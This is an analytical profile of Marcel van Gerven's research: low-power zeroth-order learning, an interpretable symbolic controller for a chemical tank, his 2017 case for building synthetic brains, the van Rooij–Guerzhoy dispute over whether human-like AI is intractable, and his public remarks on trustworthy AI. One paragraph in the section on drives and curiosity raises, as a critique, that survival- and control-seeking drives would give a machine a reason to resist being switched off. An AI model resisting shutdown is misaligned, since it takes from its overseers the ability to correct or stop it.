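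Doubts remain about training from scratch. In *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue that zeroth-order optimization is "underexplored, not underpowered" and recommend searching in a small subspace of the parameters, but they acknowledge that most attempts to train from scratch use small networks. García Fernández and his co-authors are more optimistic in their review. They cite a recurrent network with up to a billion parameters, but add that the method needed a great deal of parallel computing. Backpropagation remains the better choice wherever the hardware allows it.

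### From simulation to chips

The strongest case for using the Nijmegen methods is therefore on hardware where backpropagation works badly. So far the evidence comes from simulations. García Fernández and colleagues name Intel's Loihi, a neuromorphic chip, as a possible target, but their rule would first need a version for spiking neurons. They expect the extra runs to add little time because such chips work in microseconds, much faster than most of the environments they would act in. Testing whether the chips would also save energy overall requires a working device.

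Much of this research at Donders shares its funding with the work on brain interfaces. The Dutch Brain Interface Initiative funded Ornstein-Uhlenbeck adaptation, the reward-based rule and the study of node perturbation. This research suits brain interfaces because a device in contact with a changing brain would benefit from learning continuously on little power. Radboud also takes part in 10X-Factor(y), a 2026 Dutch national programme.

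### The ASMPT lab and a controller people can read

Van Gerven's industrial research has separate funding. He directs an ICAI lab run in partnership with ASMPT, a company that makes equipment for assembling and packaging computer chips. The lab is part of ROBUST, a programme for trustworthy AI with 17 new labs and a total budget of 87 million euros, of which NWO provides 25 million.

One ROBUST project, partly funded by ASMPT, concerns automatic control. A neural network can control a machine well, but engineers can't easily tell why it made a particular adjustment. In *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) instead search for controllers written as short equations. Genetic programming, also a zeroth-order method, starts with random formulas, scores each on the task, and produces a new generation by swapping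 parts between good formulas and making random changes. Longer formulas lose points, which keeps the results readable.

The industrial test was a simulated stirred tank, in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and the controller adjusts the flow of coolant. The controller had to hold the tank at a set temperature, with noisy temperature readings and no measurement of the chemical's concentration. Properties of the tank also varied from trial to trial. De Vries and his co-authors therefore gave the formulas a memory, in the form of two variables, a₁ and a₂, that change continuously with the readings. The best controller set the coolant flow u as follows, where T* is the desired temperature:

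u = a₁²a₂ + 2a₁ log(T*)

The equation for a₁ makes it settle at 2.92, while a₂ responds to the gap between the actual and desired temperatures. Once a₁ has settled, the flow is about 8.5 times a₂ plus an amount that depends only on the target. An engineer can check this by hand, although the equation for a₂ is harder to interpret.

This controller scored −845, where higher is better, against −1,018 for the best neural network and −1,059 for the best formula without memory. It had 27 elements (operations, variables and constants), compared with 215 for the network. It also kept the temperature near the target when the target changed during a run, when the incoming chemicals grew warmer, and when the sensor noise quadrupled.

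These scores are the best of 20 runs with each method. Some other runs produced formulas with memory that did much worse than any formula without it, so a user would have to run the search several times and test the results. The neural network was also small and was still improving when training stopped. Formulas with memory beat the network in three of the paper's seven experiments. They are a reasonable choice where people need to inspect the controller, but the tests covered only simulated textbook systems, none of which was a chip-making machine.

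## His published views on strong AI and on the benefits and harms of AI

Van Gerven set out the larger aim of this research in *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (2017), a single-author review supported by his Vidi grant. He wants to understand natural intelligence, the kind that animals and people have, and to achieve strong AI, meaning machines with human-level general intelligence. He thinks the two goals depend on the same theory and that building artificial brains serves both.

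### The case for synthetic brains

Van Gerven takes the brain as proof that a physical system can be intelligent, a premise that anyone who believes the brain produces the mind will accept. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, while the human cortex has about 20 billion neurons. He argues that in both species the nervous system exists to turn what the animal senses into actions that help it survive. Evolution needed billions of years to get from single cells to people, however, so the existence of brains is weak evidence that engineers can build one.

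His next premise comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who held that it is much easier to understand a complex system by building it than by observing it from outside. In Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, a toy car has two light sensors, each driving the opposite wheel. The car turns towards a lamp and speeds up, as if to attack it. An observer might attribute a complicated motive to the car, but its builder knows that the behaviour comes from just two wires.

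This is less true of a trained neural network, because people can build one without understanding its weights. Van Gerven acknowledges the problem in a footnote, quoting two earlier researchers who wrote that networks and brains, once opened, both look like "a big pile of goo". Still, researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, change any weight and rerun it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain.

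Van Gerven chose neural networks after comparing them with four other approaches. In artificial life, complex behaviour is meant to emerge from simple rules, but nobody knows whether it would reach the complexity of an organism. Detailed simulations of cells need far more data than neuroscientists have, and he doubted that the Human Brain Project could meet its original aim of modelling the human brain within a decade. Programs that manipulate symbols depend on which symbols their designers choose. Probabilistic models, the tradition in which he did his doctorate, describe what an ideal reasoner would conclude but can neglect the mechanism. Neural networks leave out most biological detail, which makes them simple enough to train on large amounts of data, and by 2017 they already matched people on some tasks.

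He also cites the mathematical result that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer has enough units. The result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Finally, van Gerven holds that a synthetic brain explains a natural one if the two correspond in how they function, and his studies of the visual cortex are part of his evidence that they can. He borrows three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrates them with the barn owl. The owl's problem is to locate prey from sound, its method is to compare when a sound reaches each ear, and the physical mechanism is a set of neurons that respond when signals from both ears arrive together. Following Tomaso Poggio, van Gerven adds that a full explanation must also cover how the owl learned this skill and how its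 species evolved it.

### Drives, curiosity and consciousness

Van Gerven then asks what strong AI would need beyond the networks of 2017, most of which did one thing well. A machine in the real world would have to keep learning without overwriting old skills, and apply what it had learned in simulation when conditions changed. He suggests giving it drives that ensure its long-term survival. One is artificial curiosity, which rewards a machine for seeking situations that are neither fully predictable nor random. Another, empowerment, rewards it for having control over its surroundings and being able to sense it. He also mentions an incentive to produce as many offspring as possible through simulated evolution.

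These drives might make a machine more adaptable, but a machine that seeks its own survival and more control also has a reason to resist being switched off. Van Gerven does not discuss this problem in the review.

He was more cautious about whether neural networks are enough, conceding that it might seem premature to suppose that they can model all of cognition. He cited two successful systems that did not rely on networks alone. IBM's question-answering system Watson was mostly symbolic, and the Go program AlphaGo combined networks with a search through possible moves. He thought networks fell short in logical reasoning, causal inference and planning, but that research might well bring these abilities within reach in the foreseeable future. He added that the networks that achieved this might look quite different and might depend on learning rules that nobody had yet discovered.

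The review ends with a bolder claim, that designs inspired by biology could in the long run yield "curious and perhaps even conscious machines" that surpass people in intelligence, creativity, playfulness and empathy. Van Gerven describes how a machine could be curious, but not how it could be conscious. His argument is about adaptive behaviour, and it gives no way to tell whether a machine that behaves intelligently also has experiences. The remark about consciousness is therefore speculation, and his "perhaps" suggests he saw it that way too.

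### What has happened since 2017

By late 2026, AI systems based on neural networks were proving major theorems in a form that a computer could check step by step. Writing such proofs is logical reasoning by any ordinary standard, and long proofs also require planning, so van Gerven's optimism about these two abilities was justified. The proofs are weaker evidence about causal inference, which often requires predicting the effects of an intervention from incomplete observations.

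His guess about new learning rules has not come true so far. Backpropagation still trains these systems, and they owe little to recent neuroscience. One can conclude that neural networks were the right choice and that the brain was not needed as a guide. Van Gerven anticipated this view in 2017, when he quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. He conceded that an engineer who only wants a machine that does the job may not care how the brain does it.

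The other reading is that neuroscience contributed to AI early on and may do so again. The artificial neuron began as a simplified model of a real one, and brains still run on very little power and keep learning throughout life. The neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter* discussed the question with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, in *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026). According to the caption of the accompanying illustration, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still inform AI in the long term.

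The first reading better fits the record of how AI became capable. The second is a bet on what AI still lacks, and the Nijmegen work on low-power learning is a small part of that bet. Neither reading helps much with van Gerven's other goal, because a machine that proves theorems explains human reasoning only if someone can show that it reasons similarly to humans.

### Is human-level AI intractable?

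Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist who also works at the Donders Institute, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about strong AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but deny that this means people can build it. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle". They do not cite van Gerven, but their criticism applies to his argument.

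Their central claim is that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, which means that the resources it requires grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough. To prove it, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, to find a program *A* no longer than some fixed limit. The program has to satisfy

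Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random choice. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to exceed that rate by a margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

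Van Rooij and her co-authors simplify the task in other ways too. They assume that the data contain no errors and that a suitable program exists, and they allow the learning method to fail most of the time as long as its chance of success is not negligible. They argue that if even this simplified task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of *n* zeros and ones, each with a yes-or-no label. Either a short, efficient program exists that always predicts the label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to tell which. For strings of 100 digits and a typical choice of the puzzle's one free constant, "noticeably better" means being right more than about 50.1% of the time. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is intractable,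 given standard assumptions in computer science.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on examples from the source and test the resulting program on new ones. After enough repetitions, they could tell whether a perfect program exists by checking whether the best program clearly beats chance. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist, and that any AI people build in the next few decades will therefore be a "decoy", which seems human-like until somebody tests it rigorously.

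In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto describes a gap in this proof. Ingenia's method only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance it would have to learn from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources unrelated to people. A method could succeed at the first task and fail at the second, so the proof does not reach a contradiction.

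Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers specifically to people, so the same proof would show that a computer cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. The brightness example is more convincing because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the input. ImageNet is one fixed collection, whereas judging brightness stays easy for images of any size.

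Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players, for instance, make moves that the rules allow. A learning method whose design suits this structure can exploit it, as convolutional networks do with images. Van Rooij and her colleagues proved that some sources of examples are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists already knew.

One might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including some, such as encryption, whose results nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps would be part of the person's behaviour, and that learning from them may be much easier than learning from the results alone. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary procedures or only known ones, for which computer code probably exists.

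The objection defeats the proof, but the proof's conclusion could still be true. Guerzhoy states that he has not shown that human-level AI is achievable through learning. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original article.

In a later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) makes an argument close to van Gerven's first premise. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either their appearance was almost impossibly lucky, or computer scientists are wrong in their widespread belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Guerzhoy finds the second more plausible. This argument goes beyond the fact that brains exist, but evolution did not work by imitating recorded human behaviour.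 Evolution also produced one kind of brain of limited size, whereas an intractability result is about what happens as problems grow without limit.

### Understanding by making

Van Rooij and colleagues also reject what they call makeism, the belief that people can build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. Van Gerven's use of Braitenberg comes close to makeism, although he also wants to test synthetic brains against data from real ones. The case against makeism relies heavily on the flawed proof, but one part holds without it. A computer can sort a list of numbers by many procedures, and each procedure can run on very different hardware, so building a machine that sorts correctly does not show how people sort.

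Van Rooij and her co-authors want to use computer science mainly to examine theories. For example, if a theory of how people make decisions would require an impossible amount of computation, psychologists should revise it. They accept simulations as thought experiments that can show that a proposed mechanism could produce some behaviour. Van Gerven would probably agree with much of this, since he too uses Marr's levels and theories of ideal behaviour. The disagreement is about how much a working model can show. A model that also predicts new brain recordings, or the effects of damage, deserves more weight than one that only performs the task.

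### Trustworthy AI and its harms

Van Gerven comments most directly on the social effects of AI in *Trustworthy AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2024), which he wrote to present the ASMPT lab and the wider ROBUST programme. *Open Access Government* published it as a "Commercial Profile", a paid format, so it is better evidence of what he says about AI in public than of how well the lab's methods work.

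Van Gerven lists six dimensions of trustworthy AI, which guide research in ROBUST: accuracy, explainability, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety. He also distinguishes extrinsic trustworthiness, which he links to robust performance, from intrinsic trustworthiness, which he links to decisions that people can understand. A system can have one without the other, since a short formula may be easy to read and still control a machine badly. He presents the lab's readable controller for a chemical tank as having both.

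He emphasises a different aspect of explanation here than in *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence*, where he wrote that a hallmark of intelligent systems is that they can explain what they are doing, which requires a deep understanding of the world. The tank controller has no such understanding and cannot explain itself, but engineers can read its equations. This is arguably better for a factory, since a machine's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, while the equations determine what the controller does.

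Van Gerven expects AI to reduce waste in chip manufacturing, make healthcare better and more efficient, and help mitigate the environmental crisis. He also says it can disrupt political processes, contribute to autonomous weapons and worsen the global energy crisis. His own research bears most directly on the energy problem. Low-power chips and more efficient learning would reduce the energy needed for each task, although total consumption could still rise if cheaper AI led people to use it much more.

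He writes that AI methods should be trustworthy so that their use is "value-aligned", but does not say whose values he means or how to check this. A brief news search, which did not cover interviews in Dutch, found nothing further from him on alignment and no statement on existential risk, regulation or a pause in AI development.

At the end of the article, a paid profile, van Gerven cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about the benefits and dangers of automation in the late 1940s. Wiener's answer was a society based on human values "other than buying or selling". Van Gerven adds that the outcome is "our shared responsibility". He does not say how researchers, companies and governments should divide that responsibility, which is most of the difficulty with harms such as autonomous weapons.
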